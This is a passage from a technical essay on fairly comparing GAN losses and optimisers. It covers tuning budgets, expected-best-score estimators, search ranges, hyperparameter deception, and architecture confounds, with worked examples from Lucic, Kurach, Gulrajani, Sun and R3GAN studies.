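All the GANs except BEGAN used the generator and discriminator from InfoGAN, an earlier model, which resemble DCGAN's. Lucic and colleagues chose this architecture partly because none of the tested GANs was designed for it. BEGAN needs an autoencoder, so they built one from the same convolutional layers and roughly matched the total number of weights. Every model took 64 random numbers as input and trained with a batch size of 64 and the Adam optimiser, using the same learning rate for both of a GAN's networks. Training lasted 20 passes through the data on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST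 (small pictures of clothing), 40 on CelebA (celebrity faces) and 100 on CIFAR-10.

In the wide search, Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random hyperparameter settings per model and data set. In the narrow search, they drew 50 from smaller ranges, which they chose using the wide search's results on Fashion-MNIST. The narrow search simulates a practitioner tuning on one data set and then moving to another with less computing time.

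| Hyperparameter | Wide search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Adam's $\beta_1$ (weight of earlier gradients) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Discriminator updates per generator update | 1 or 5 | 1 |
| Batch normalisation in the discriminator | on or off | off for WGAN-GP and DRAGAN, otherwise on or off |
| Penalty weight (WGAN-GP, DRAGAN) | 0.1 to 100 | 0.1 to 10 |
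| Clipping value (WGAN) | 0.001 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| BEGAN's balance parameter $\gamma$ | 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

Every five passes, the program computed the FID between 10,000 generated images and 10,000 test images, and it kept the lowest value of each run. Lucic and colleagues then took the best setting from the wide search and trained it 50 more times with different seeds. They report that reproducing the experiments takes about 6.85 years on one graphics processor of the time. These are the mean FIDs and standard deviations over the repeated runs, without outliers, starting with the best model on CelebA:

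| Model | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 30.0 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 20.3 ± 5.0 |
| BEGAN | 38.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| WGAN | 41.3 ± 2.0 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 6.7 ± 0.4 |
| DRAGAN | 42.3 ± 3.0 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 0.4 |
| LSGAN | 53.9 ± 2.8* | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 7.8 ± 0.6* |
| NS GAN | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 0.5 |
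| MM GAN | 65.6 ± 4.2 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 9.8 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 85.7 ± 3.8 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 23.8 ± 0.6 |

An asterisk means that some runs failed badly, usually through mode collapse. Removing such runs makes LSGAN look more dependable than it was.

Lucic and colleagues also plotted the best FID against the tuning budget, for budgets of 5 to 70 hyperparameter settings. For each budget $k$, they drew $k$ of the 100 recorded runs at random, noted the lowest FID, and repeated this 5,000 times to get a mean and a standard deviation. They concluded that no GAN clearly dominates the others, that with a small budget the spread is too wide for any comparison to reach statistical significance, and that a "bad" method with a large budget can beat a "good" method with a small one. A table that gives each method's best score without the number of trials therefore can't show which method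 is better.

Lucic and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on FID. They trained the models on simple grey-scale drawings of triangles, for which a program can calculate how far any image is from the nearest true triangle. This let them measure precision, the share of generated images that are close to a triangle, and recall, the share of test triangles that the generator can closely reproduce. NS GAN and WGAN did well on both, but many of the models did poorly even on this easy task.

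### Does the table support the headline?

The abstract concludes that most models "can reach similar scores with enough hyperparameter optimization and random restarts" and that no tested algorithm consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN (NS GAN). The second claim fits the table badly. WGAN has a lower mean than NS GAN on all four data sets, and the lowest mean of all eight models on every data set except CelebA. Its lead over NS GAN is a negligible 0.1 points on MNIST, but 3.3, 5.0 and 13.7 points on the other three. Those three gaps are large compared with the uncertainty of a mean over about 50 runs, which is roughly 0.4 points for the difference on CIFAR-10.

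The scores on CelebA are also hard to call "similar". WGAN-GP scores 30.0 and NS GAN 55.0, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 3.3.

The original reading has some support, though. The 50 repeated runs measure how much the score of one chosen setting varies with the seed, but not how lucky the search was to find that setting, because there was only one wide search per model and data set. Another 100 random settings might have turned up a better NS GAN on CIFAR-10, where WGAN leads by only 3.3 points. It seems less likely that they would close a gap of 25 points on CelebA. In the narrow search, the ranges chosen on Fashion-MNIST worked well for NS GAN on other data sets, whereas WGAN was more sensitive to the change. "Consistently" is a reasonable word if it includes this kind of reliability. WGAN-GP, the best model on CelebA, is the worst of the seven GANs on MNIST, so the study gives no general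 ranking.

The evidence that tuning matters is much stronger. On CIFAR-10, WGAN had an FID of 154.5 with its recommended hyperparameters and 55.2 after tuning. That 99.3-point improvement is about three times the 31.9-point gap between the best and worst tuned GANs on the same dataset. On CelebA, tuning improved WGAN's FID from 97.9 to 41.3. The recommended values came from experiments with other networks, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but a later author who copies them into a new network makes the same mistake.

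The study does not show that the losses are equivalent. It used one small architecture, and Lucic and colleagues say that larger networks on harder data might bring out larger differences. Real training images have an FID of about 5 against the CIFAR-10 test images, while the best tuned GAN scored 55.2, which left plenty of room for differences between the methods to appear with better networks. The shared learning rate may also have held back some methods, such as a WGAN that works best when its discriminator's learning rate is ten times its generator's.

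### The expected best score after k trials

The dependence on budget follows from simple probability. Suppose a program draws $k$ settings at random and independently, and the runs produce scores $S_1,\dots,S_k$, of which the authors report the lowest, $S^*_k$. The lowest score is above some value $s$ only if all $k$ scores are, so

$$P(S^*_k > s) = P(S > s)^k$$

Now let a method have a good score $g$ with probability $p$ and a bad score $b$ otherwise. All $k$ trials turn out badly with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the expected best score is

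$$\mathbb{E}[S^*_k] = g + (b-g)(1-p)^k$$

In an invented example, method A has an FID of 30 with probability 0.1 and 60 otherwise, and method B has an FID of 35 with probability 0.5 and 60 otherwise. After $k$ independent trials, A's expected best FID is $30 + 30\cdot 0.9^k$ and B's is $35 + 25\cdot 0.5^k$.

| Trials per method | Method A | Method B | Lower expected FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.00 | 47.50 | B |
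| 5 | 47.71 | 35.78 | B |
| 10 | 40.46 | 35.02 | B |
| 17 | 35.003 | 35.000 | B |
| 18 | 34.50 | 35.00 | A |
| 50 | 30.15 | 35.00 | A |

B leads up to 17 trials, and A leads from 18 onwards. Both methods had the same budget in every row, so each row is a fair comparison, but which method wins depends on the size of that budget. B is better for somebody who can run only ten trials, while A is better for a company with hundreds of processors.

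Unequal budgets are much worse. If method A gets 50 trials and a retrained copy of it gets only 5, the expected gap between their best scores is 47.71 - 30.15 = 17.56 points. A reader who sees only those two scores would mistake the gap for a large improvement.

Besides the expected score, another possible criterion is the probability that one method beats the other in a single pair of searches. A beats B whenever at least one of its trials reaches 30, which has probability $1-0.9^k$. This exceeds one half from seven trials onwards. Between 7 and 17 trials, A wins more often than it loses, but B has the lower expected score because A's score is so bad when it fails. Any claim that a method is "better at a budget of ten" should specify whether "better" refers to the expected score or the probability of winning.

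### Estimating the curve from recorded trials

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, but any group that tuned by random search already has the scores of its trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to turn those scores into a curve without training anything more. For a score where lower is better, their formula becomes

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[S^*_k] = \sum_s s\,\big(\hat P(S \ge s)^k - \hat P(S > s)^k\big)$$

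where $\hat P$ is the share of recorded trials that meet the condition. Lucic and colleagues approximated the same quantity by drawing 5,000 random samples. The formula gives it exactly, so it avoids the error from that random drawing, though both approaches still suffer if the number of recorded trials is small.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased. Suppose a method scores 30 or 60 with equal probability, so the true expected best of two trials is 37.5. With two recorded trials, the formula gives 37.5 if they scored 30 and 60, 30 if both scored 30, and 60 if both scored 60. Averaged over all possible pairs, the estimate is 41.25, which is 3.75 points too pessimistic. The bias arises because the formula allows the same recorded trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the best score over all groups of $k$ different recorded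 trials removes it.

Removing an estimator's bias does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators by how often each led to a wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased estimators led to the fewest errors, apparently because they vary less from one hyperparameter search to the next.

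The crossover in the invented example also occurs with real models. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues tuned two models that rate how positive film reviews are, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings for each. A simple logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten settings, and a neural network had the higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. With all 50 settings, the best accuracies were 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for the regression. A normal results table would show only these two numbers.

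Trials also differ in how long they take. One run of the regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, and one run of the network took 39 seconds on a GPU, so 25 regressions could be run in the time it took to run one network. The same problem arises for GANs when one method updates its discriminator five times per generator update and another only once. Dodge and colleagues suggest converting trials into running time, but they add that the quality of the code then affects the comparison, and they doubt there is any simple way to make a comparison fair.

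A reader can sometimes draw a firm conclusion from a comparison with unequal tuning budgets. If the method with fewer trials scores better, more trials should only increase its lead. But if the method with more trials scores better, the difference could come from the method, the budget or both. Readers seldom have the information to judge this. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on natural language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, 10% reported the number of trials, and 8% reported the search ranges.

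### Search ranges can reverse a ranking

Giving two methods the same number of tuning trials can still favour one of them, because its search range may be better. Choi and colleagues tested this on a well-known 2017 claim by Wilson and colleagues that the Adam optimiser gives worse image classifiers than plain gradient descent. They first followed the original procedure, tuning only the learning rate, and Adam did worse. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, a constant that Adam adds to a denominator, all four optimisers in the comparison reached nearly the same test error.

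Most authors leave Adam's $\epsilon$ at its default of $10^{-8}$, since it is meant to prevent division by zero. Choi and colleagues found that its best value varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. With a very large $\epsilon$, Adam behaves almost like gradient descent with momentum. A fully tuned Adam therefore can't do worse than momentum, because the search could always choose values that make it behave like momentum. In their experiments, once all the hyperparameters were tuned, the more general optimiser never did worse than its special cases, within the margin of error. If a paper reports that a general method does worse than one of its special cases, the cause is probably an inadequate hyperparameter search.

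Lucic and colleagues describe DRAGAN as the non-saturating GAN (NS GAN) with an added gradient penalty. With a penalty weight of zero it would be NS GAN, so after full tuning it shouldn't score worse. Yet DRAGAN's mean FID is higher, and so worse, than NS GAN's on three of the four data sets, by 11.3 points on CIFAR-10. One possible explanation is that the wide search drew the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100, which never included zero. Another is that DRAGAN used the minimax generator loss, as in the formula that Lucic and colleagues print for it. Setting the penalty weight to zero would then give the minimax GAN (MM GAN), which DRAGAN beats on all four data sets, as expected.

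Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this problem hyperparameter deception. They repeated the comparison between Adam and gradient descent with two search ranges and got opposite conclusions. The confidence intervals did not reveal this dependence on the range, because significance tests account only for the randomness within one search, not for the choice of range.

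Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that may run any searches it likes within a time limit $t$ and may also hide some of the results. Write $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the reader concludes $p$", where $p$ might be "A is better than B", and $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can bring this about within time $t$". A comparison is safe from deception if

$$\neg(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p)$$

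The demon must not be able to lead the reader to conclude $p$ from one hyperparameter search and the opposite from another. The demon represents the worst case, but an honest researcher who picks a search range out of habit may mislead the reader in the same way by accident.

Their practical defence is to run a larger random search than necessary, divide the trials into groups, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. To test a relaxed version of this rule, they ran 200 trials per optimiser, drew 10,000 small subsamples, and counted how many supported each conclusion. About 79% indicated that gradient descent does not outperform Adam, which is enough to accept that conclusion at a 75% threshold but not enough to conclude anything at 80%. The method guards against contradictory conclusions but can still accept a false one, and its mathematical guarantee holds only if the allowed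 search ranges aren't too different.

Cooper and colleagues also recommend extending each range until the scores get clearly worse. Choi and colleagues similarly checked that none of their best values lay at the edge of a range. Either check would be easy to add to a GAN paper. If the baseline's best learning rate is the highest one tried, a higher one might have improved its score, so that score shouldn't count as tuned.

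### A recent parallel: optimisers for language models

The problem continued after the GAN papers of the 2010s. Papers on new optimisers for training language models often reported that these optimisers reached the same quality as AdamW in half the training. Wen and colleagues traced much of this advantage to the baseline. Many of the papers had used AdamW with the learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters (trainable weights), changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup reported for the new optimisers.

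They then compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they started near the values recommended for each optimiser, varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They stopped when no further change helped, rather than after a fixed number of trials. This procedure measures how good each optimiser is once further tuning has stopped helping, so the result depends less on an arbitrary tuning budget. It can still miss improvements that need two changes at once.

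After this tuning, no optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. The earlier paper whose claim came closest to these measurements was one of the few that had tuned AdamW separately. Still, on models of up to 520 million parameters, optimisers that treat the weights of a layer as a matrix were consistently faster than those that treat each weight separately. The table of Lucic and colleagues shows a rather similar pattern, in which better tuning makes the gaps smaller and less predictable but does not remove all of them.

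Small tuning errors were enough to change the ranking of the optimisers. Soap, one of the best in the study, lost its advantage over a weaker one called Mars when its learning rate was twice the best value. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar benchmark at about the same time and found that Mars beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues used much smaller batches in their most carefully tuned experiments.

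### Are methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage?

Giving each method the same number of trials disadvantages those with more hyperparameters, because a random search must find good values for more of them at once. Suppose that a third of each hyperparameter's range works well and that a trial succeeds only if all its values are good. With two hyperparameters, one trial in nine succeeds, and a search needs 26 trials for a 95% chance of at least one success. With three, one in 27 succeeds, and the search needs 80 trials. In the wide search of Lucic and colleagues, NS GAN had four hyperparameters, WGAN and WGAN-GP had five, and BEGAN had six.

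Lucic and colleagues accept that a fixed tuning budget puts methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage, but "consider this fair as it reflects the experience of practitioners". That makes sense for choosing a method, because anyone who adopts WGAN-GP has to find a penalty weight, and a comparison that ignored this work would make the method look easier to use than it is. The argument is weaker for testing whether the gradient penalty improves the images, because a poor score might only mean that the search was too short. In this study, WGAN had one more hyperparameter than NS GAN and still had the better (lower) mean on every data set, so the disadvantage strengthens the case for WGAN.

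Authors can reduce the disadvantage by fixing the extra hyperparameter at a recommended value. Choi and colleagues would count the result as a different method, since they treat Adam with a default $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ as two optimisers. Similarly, "WGAN-GP with a penalty weight of 10" needs less tuning than "WGAN-GP", but its best score may be worse. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) benchmarked fifteen optimisers on eight tasks and found that trying several with default values worked about as well as tuning one. This gives some support to comparing methods at their defaults, but WGAN's FID of 154.5 at its recommended settings suggests that GAN users can't rely on defaults.

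The other option is to allow more trials for the method with more hyperparameters. Rubenstein, Li and Roblek (2018) took this option in *An Empirical Study of Generative Models with Encoders* when they tested BiGAN, a GAN that also learns an encoder network to turn images back into generator inputs. Some versions of BiGAN had an extra loss, whose weight $\lambda$ needed tuning. The researchers searched the same optimiser settings for every model and added a fixed grid of $\lambda$ values for those versions, which therefore had more training runs than the rest.

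With the larger tuning budget, Rubenstein and colleagues found that the extra loss made BiGAN better at reconstructing images, but many of its runs failed, and the results depended strongly on $\lambda$. They recommend one of these versions to people who have enough computing power to tune it. For everyone else, they suggest training an ordinary GAN and then fitting an encoder to it, which has no extra loss weight to tune.

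## Must the architecture be the same if a method was designed for its own?

Even with equal tuning, a new loss looks better than it is if it is trained on a better network than the old loss. Training both losses on the same network removes this confounder. But researchers sometimes develop a loss and a network together, and then a shared network can be unfair to one of the losses. Usually the best remedy is to train each loss on both networks, which takes only two more configurations than the ordinary comparison.

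### Four scores instead of two

In an invented example, a paper introduces a new loss together with a new network. These are the FIDs of all four combinations:

| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss | 20 | 10 |
| New loss | 18 | 9 |

The paper reports only the old system, with an FID of 20, and the new one, with an FID of 9, and attributes the 11-point difference to the loss. But changing the loss alone lowers the FID by 2 points on the old network and by 1 point on the new one, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the network.

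The 11 points can be divided in two ways. Changing the loss first gives 2 + 9, and changing the network first gives 10 + 1. The two answers differ because of an interaction, which means that the effect of the method depends on the architecture. If $g(a)$ is the gain from the new method on architecture $a$, the interaction $I$ is the difference between two gains:

$$g(a) = F(m_{old},a) - F(m_{new},a), \qquad I = g(a_{old}) - g(a_{new})$$

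Here $I = 2 - 1 = 1$. With an interaction of zero, a matched comparison on either network would measure the same gain.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale. In percentages, the new loss lowers the FID by 10% on both networks, so there is no interaction. A reversal is more serious because no change of scale would remove it. If the new loss scored 11 on the new network instead of 9, it would be better on one network and worse on the other.

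### A loss whose gain depends on the network

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, published several such squares for real networks. They compared the standard loss with a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator judges a real and a generated image as a pair:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-(D(x)-D(G(z)))}\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's raw output, and only the difference between the two outputs matters. The generator tries to push that difference the other way.

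Sun and colleagues expected an improvement because the relativistic loss has no bad local minima, while the standard loss has many. Suppose there are $n$ real images and $n$ generated ones, each an exact copy of some real image. There are $n^n$ ways to choose the copies, and only $n!$ of them cover every real image. Sun and colleagues proved that under the standard loss each of the other $n^n - n!$ arrangements is a bad local minimum, which small changes can't escape without first making the loss worse. For three images, there are 27 - 6 = 21 of these. The proof assumes very capable networks, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on the relativistic loss will reach an arrangement that covers every real image. Since wide networks seem to escape bad local minima more easily, Sun and colleagues predicted that the relativistic loss would help most on narrow ones.

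These are their FIDs on CIFAR-10. All rows except the first use spectral normalisation.

| Network | Standard loss | Relativistic loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, no spectral normalisation | 49.13 | 33.79 | 15.34 |
| Plain convolutional | 28.07 | 27.16 | 0.91 |
| Plain convolutional, quarter width | 52.63 | 45.37 | 7.26 |
| Residual | 20.13 | 19.31 | 0.82 |
| Residual, half width | 23.29 | 21.78 | 1.51 |
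| Residual, quarter width | 45.20 | 31.26 | 13.94 |

The relativistic loss improves a GAN by 0.82 to 15.34 points, so no single figure describes its benefit. A paper that compared the standard loss in the first row with the relativistic loss in the fourth would report a gain of 29.82 points, but on the residual network the loss accounts for 0.82 of those points.

The prediction about width holds up well in this table but less well on STL-10, another set of photographs. There the residual network gains 1.56 points at full width, 2.21 at half width and 1.48 at quarter width, so the gain barely changes with width. The plain network without spectral normalisation does worse with the relativistic loss, scoring 52.54 against 50.38 with the standard loss. The paper's table prints this gap of 2.16 without a sign, so it is easy to mistake for another gain.

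### Changing one component at a time

The study that Kurach and colleagues released in 2018 and published in 2019 covers more methods. They couldn't afford to test every combination, so they ran their three experiments on celebrity faces and bedroom photographs, both at 128 by 128 pixels, as follows:

- To compare penalties and normalisation, they fixed the non-saturating loss and a residual network called ResNet19. They tried batch, layer and spectral normalisation, the gradient penalty, DRAGAN's penalty, a penalty on large weights, and none of these.
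- To compare losses, they kept ResNet19 and tried the non-saturating, least-squares and Wasserstein losses, with spectral normalisation or the gradient penalty.
- To compare architectures, they fixed the non-saturating loss and set ResNet19 against SNDCGAN, again with spectral normalisation, the gradient penalty or neither.

SNDCGAN is a plain stack of convolutional layers, adapted from DCGAN. ResNet19 has five residual blocks in the generator and six in the discriminator. Each block passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the output of a shortcut connection.

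Kurach and colleagues took 24 hyperparameter settings from the literature by combining three learning rates, two penalty weights and four sets of values for Adam and the number of discriminator updates. They trained each setting with five seeds and used the median FID. They then tried 240 more settings using Bayesian optimisation, in which a program uses the scores so far to choose the next settings. This search ran for 12 rounds of ten settings with one discriminator update per generator update, and another 12 rounds with five. Testing every combination of the three losses, seven penalty and normalisation options and two networks this way would take up to 15,120 training runs per data set.

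Spectral normalisation improved the images with all three losses and on both networks. The gradient penalty sometimes helped, but it didn't make training stable, and finding a good weight for it took many trials. The penalty worked better with five discriminator updates per generator update. Batch normalisation in the discriminator made the scores worse. Kurach and colleagues found no reason to prefer another loss to the non-saturating one, and they judged the two networks comparable. Combining the gradient penalty with spectral or layer normalisation improved the results slightly further but required a lot of computation.

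An experiment that changes one component at a time can miss interactions between components. However, the architecture experiment tested two components in combination. The appendix lists the best median FIDs at the settings from the literature. The results in the CIFAR-10 rows are for a smaller residual network.

| Data | Network | No normalisation | Spectral normalisation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
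| CIFAR-10 | SNDCGAN | 29.75 | 26.66 | 3.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 31.40 | 23.57 | 7.83 |
| Bedrooms | SNDCGAN | 180.36 | 63.46 | 116.90 |
| Bedrooms | ResNet19 | 160.97 | 70.30 | 90.67 |

Spectral normalisation helps in every row, so its benefit clearly doesn't depend on one network. However, adding it seems to change which network is better on both data sets. This reversal is not firm, because the residual network is better in all four comparisons if we use the best of the five runs at these settings instead of the median.

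The interaction is larger on celebrity faces. Spectral normalisation lowers SNDCGAN's median FID from 66.42 to 31.14. ResNet19's median is 43.73 without normalisation, and its two best normalised settings both use layer normalisation, scoring 32.46 and 40.58. That ranking appears to cover all the schemes. If it does, spectral normalisation scored no lower than 40.58 on ResNet19, a gain of at most 3.15 points. The Bayesian search may have found better settings for it. Still, someone who tried only the published settings would have chosen layer normalisation for ResNet19 and spectral normalisation for SNDCGAN.

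### Two networks with the same name

A shared architecture also has to be the same in its details. For residual networks, the details that Kurach and colleagues found missing from papers include the order of the layers in a block, where the activation function goes, when the block enlarges or shrinks the image, and how many filters it has. They found six differences between their own residual network and the published code of Miyato and colleagues, and tested each on CIFAR-10:

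- the shortcut in the discriminator passes its input on unchanged, instead of through a convolution
- the middle of a discriminator block has as many channels as its input, not as its output
- the discriminator's first block has a special layout
- the discriminator adds up its final features instead of averaging them
- the generator ends in a different output function, with a matching range of pixel values
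- a small constant in the generator's batch normalisation is twice as large

Only the second change did noticeable harm by itself. A colour image has three channels, so the first block had to pass everything through three channels. The special first block avoids this, and with both changes the FID was as good as before. The original code was therefore fine, but a researcher who copied only one of these details would get a worse network and might blame the loss.

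Kurach and colleagues found that these details had a minor effect overall. They tested the details only on CIFAR-10, with spectral normalisation and the non-saturating loss, so the effect might be larger for a less stable method.

### Two hundred networks instead of one

A method can also be valuable because it works on many networks, even if it wins on none by much. Gulrajani and colleagues made this claim for the gradient penalty, with the test on 200 random architectures described earlier. They started from DCGAN and drew the activation functions, the depth (4 to 20 layers), the number of filters and the use of normalisation at random, separately for each network. This gives 9,216 possible architectures. The result depends on how high an Inception Score counts as success:

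| Score above | Only WGAN-GP | Both | Neither | Only standard GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 88 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.0 | 104 | 5 | 90 | 1 |
| 8.0 | 34 | 0 | 165 | 1 |

WGAN-GP leads at every threshold here, so its lead doesn't depend on which one Gulrajani and colleagues chose. At 7.0, it succeeded on 109 networks and the standard GAN on 6. An ordinary DCGAN scored 7.24 in the same experiment, so the standard loss can evidently pass 7.0 on a network developed for it, but it seldom does on a random variation. A comparison on DCGAN alone would not have shown this difference.

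The 200 pairs are not perfectly matched. Each method ran at its own recommended settings, and WGAN-GP by default updates its discriminator five times per generator update. In architectures with discriminator normalisation, the standard GAN used batch normalisation and WGAN-GP used layer normalisation. In the study by Kurach and colleagues, batch normalisation hurt the discriminator, while layer normalisation improved ResNet19 by 11.27 points on faces without a gradient penalty. Some of WGAN-GP's lead may therefore come from layer normalisation. Training the standard GAN with layer normalisation as well would have settled this.

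Gulrajani and colleagues used the same design for a smaller question, whether their penalty should apply to slopes below 1 as well as above 1. Over 174 random architectures, the two-sided penalty scored better 100 times and the one-sided penalty 77 times. (These add up to 177, so one of the numbers must be wrong.) They note that the difference is not statistically significant and that some settings probably favour the one-sided version. If they had tested only one network, they would have found a winner but could not have seen how uncertain the result was.

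### How much of R3GAN's improvement comes from its loss?

The clearest recent case of a loss and a network developed together is R3GAN. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined the relativistic loss with two penalties on the discriminator's slope:

$$R_1 = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert\nabla D(G(z))\rVert^2\big]$$

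$R_1$ penalizes the discriminator's slope on real images, and $R_2$ penalizes it on generated ones. Both pull the slope toward 0, rather than toward 1 as the WGAN-GP penalty does, so that a generator that already matches the data is not pushed to change.

The parts of this loss do different jobs, as a toy problem shows. The real data is always 0, the generator produces a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator is $D(x) = \psi x$. The standard and the relativistic loss then lead to identical updates, under which $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant in the limit of very small steps. Training circles the solution forever. Either penalty adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and the behaviour near the solution then depends on

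$$\lambda = -\tfrac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\tfrac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

where $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$. Both values have a negative real part, so training spirals or slides inward. (The paper prints $f'(0)$ without the square, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Convergence in this problem comes entirely from the penalty. The relativistic part is there to prevent mode collapse.

Huang and colleagues turned StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN for faces, into R3GAN one change at a time and measured the FID on FFHQ, a set of face photographs. StyleGAN2 already used the standard loss with $R_1$.

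| Configuration | Change | FID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | StyleGAN2 | 7.516 | |
| B | ten features of StyleGAN2 removed | 12.46 | +4.94 |
| C | relativistic loss | 11.77 | -0.69 |
| C | $R_2$ added | 11.65 | -0.12 |
| D | residual blocks in both networks | 10.17 | -1.48 |
| D | generator's output skips removed | 9.95 | -0.22 |
| E | grouped convolutions and wider layers | 7.507 | -2.44 |
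| E | blocks widest in the middle | 7.045 | -0.46 |

Grouped convolutions connect each filter to only some of the channels. This saves weights, which Huang and colleagues spent on wider layers.

From B to E, the FID falls by 5.42 points. The loss accounts for 0.81 points (15%) and the new network for the other 85%. Part of the network's share may come from its size, because the generator grew from 18.9 to 23.4 million parameters at the first residual step. The table also groups ten removals together in B. Finding out which of them caused the 4.94-point rise in FID, and in which combinations, would take up to 1,024 configurations.

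Huang and colleagues say they lacked the computing time to measure how much their scores vary between runs, so small differences, such as the 0.12 points for $R_2$, could easily be due to chance. They also stopped training every configuration after the discriminator had seen 5 million real images, and kept most hyperparameters from StyleGAN2. The learning rate was an exception. It had to be lowered by a factor of 50 after the removals in B, which shows how poorly inherited values can fit.

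Under these conditions, R3GAN beats StyleGAN2 by only 0.47 FID points. The abstract's claim that it surpasses StyleGAN2 is based on a larger gap, between StyleGAN2's published 3.78 and the 2.75 that R3GAN reached after training on 200 million images with tuned hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10, the paper compares R3GAN's 1.96 with the familiar 14.73 for BigGAN, though StudioGAN had already got 4.16 with BigGAN.

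Does the figure of 15% do the loss justice? Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss is what allowed them to modernise the network. If so, the old loss might have failed on network E, and the loss would deserve much more credit. The ablation can't settle this, because it has no run with StyleGAN2's loss on network E. There is indirect evidence from a smaller experiment on StackedMNIST, a set of images with 1,000 combinations of digits. On a small residual network without normalisation layers, Huang and colleagues counted how many combinations the generator learned to produce:

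| | $R_1$ only | $R_1$ and $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | diverged | 693 |
| Relativistic loss | diverged | 1,000 |

This network trains successfully only with $R_2$, while on faces $R_2$ improved the score by 0.12 points and the relativistic loss trained without trouble on $R_1$ alone. In another table of the same paper, StyleGAN2, with its own network and loss, produced 940 of the 1,000 combinations. So the old loss can work on this data but failed on a particular network, which makes the enabling argument plausible for network E but doesn't prove it.

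Later papers have used R3GAN's loss with other networks. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) used it with fully connected residual layers, and *AgentGarten* (2026) with a small trainable head on top of a frozen network. These experiments show that the loss doesn't require R3GAN's architecture, but neither compares it with an older loss on the same network.

### The case against a shared network

The objection to strict matching is that no network is neutral. Researchers usually developed the shared network alongside particular methods, and those methods have an advantage when it is used.

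Some methods, such as BEGAN with its autoencoder, can't use a shared network, and others can use one only at a disadvantage. Gulrajani and colleagues explain that the gradient penalty treats each image separately, so it isn't valid with batch normalisation, which makes the discriminator's output for one image depend on the rest of the batch. But the original WGAN, which clips weights, used batch normalisation in all its experiments, and Gulrajani and colleagues found that it partly made up for the problems of clipping. In 12-layer networks without it, the gradients either exploded or vanished at all three clipping values they tried. A single discriminator for both methods therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage, whether or not it uses batch normalisation.

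The relativistic loss has a similar problem. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) tested it on DCGAN and found it generally less stable than the Wasserstein loss. Without extra regularisation, its mean FID on MNIST was 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3, which suggests that some runs failed completely. This fits the view of Huang and colleagues, who consider the relativistic loss to need gradient penalties and to be incompatible with batch normalisation, a standard part of DCGAN. Researchers who used DCGAN as the common network in a benchmark could have dismissed the loss for this reason alone.

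Matching architectures can also hide a method's main benefit. In another invented example, the old loss gets an FID of 20 on the old network but fails on the new one, with an FID of 150. The new loss gets 20 on the old network and 9 on the new one. A matched comparison on the old network would show no benefit, even though reaching 9 required the new loss. WGAN-GP had partly this kind of benefit, because its stability let Gulrajani and colleagues explore networks that gave better images.

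This is a good objection to using one network, particularly an old one, but it doesn't justify comparing the new system with the old one and crediting the loss. In the first invented table, the researchers behind the new system could have made the same claim, that their loss made their network possible. The old loss's score of 10 on the new network would have shown that the claim was false.

### Testing the alternatives

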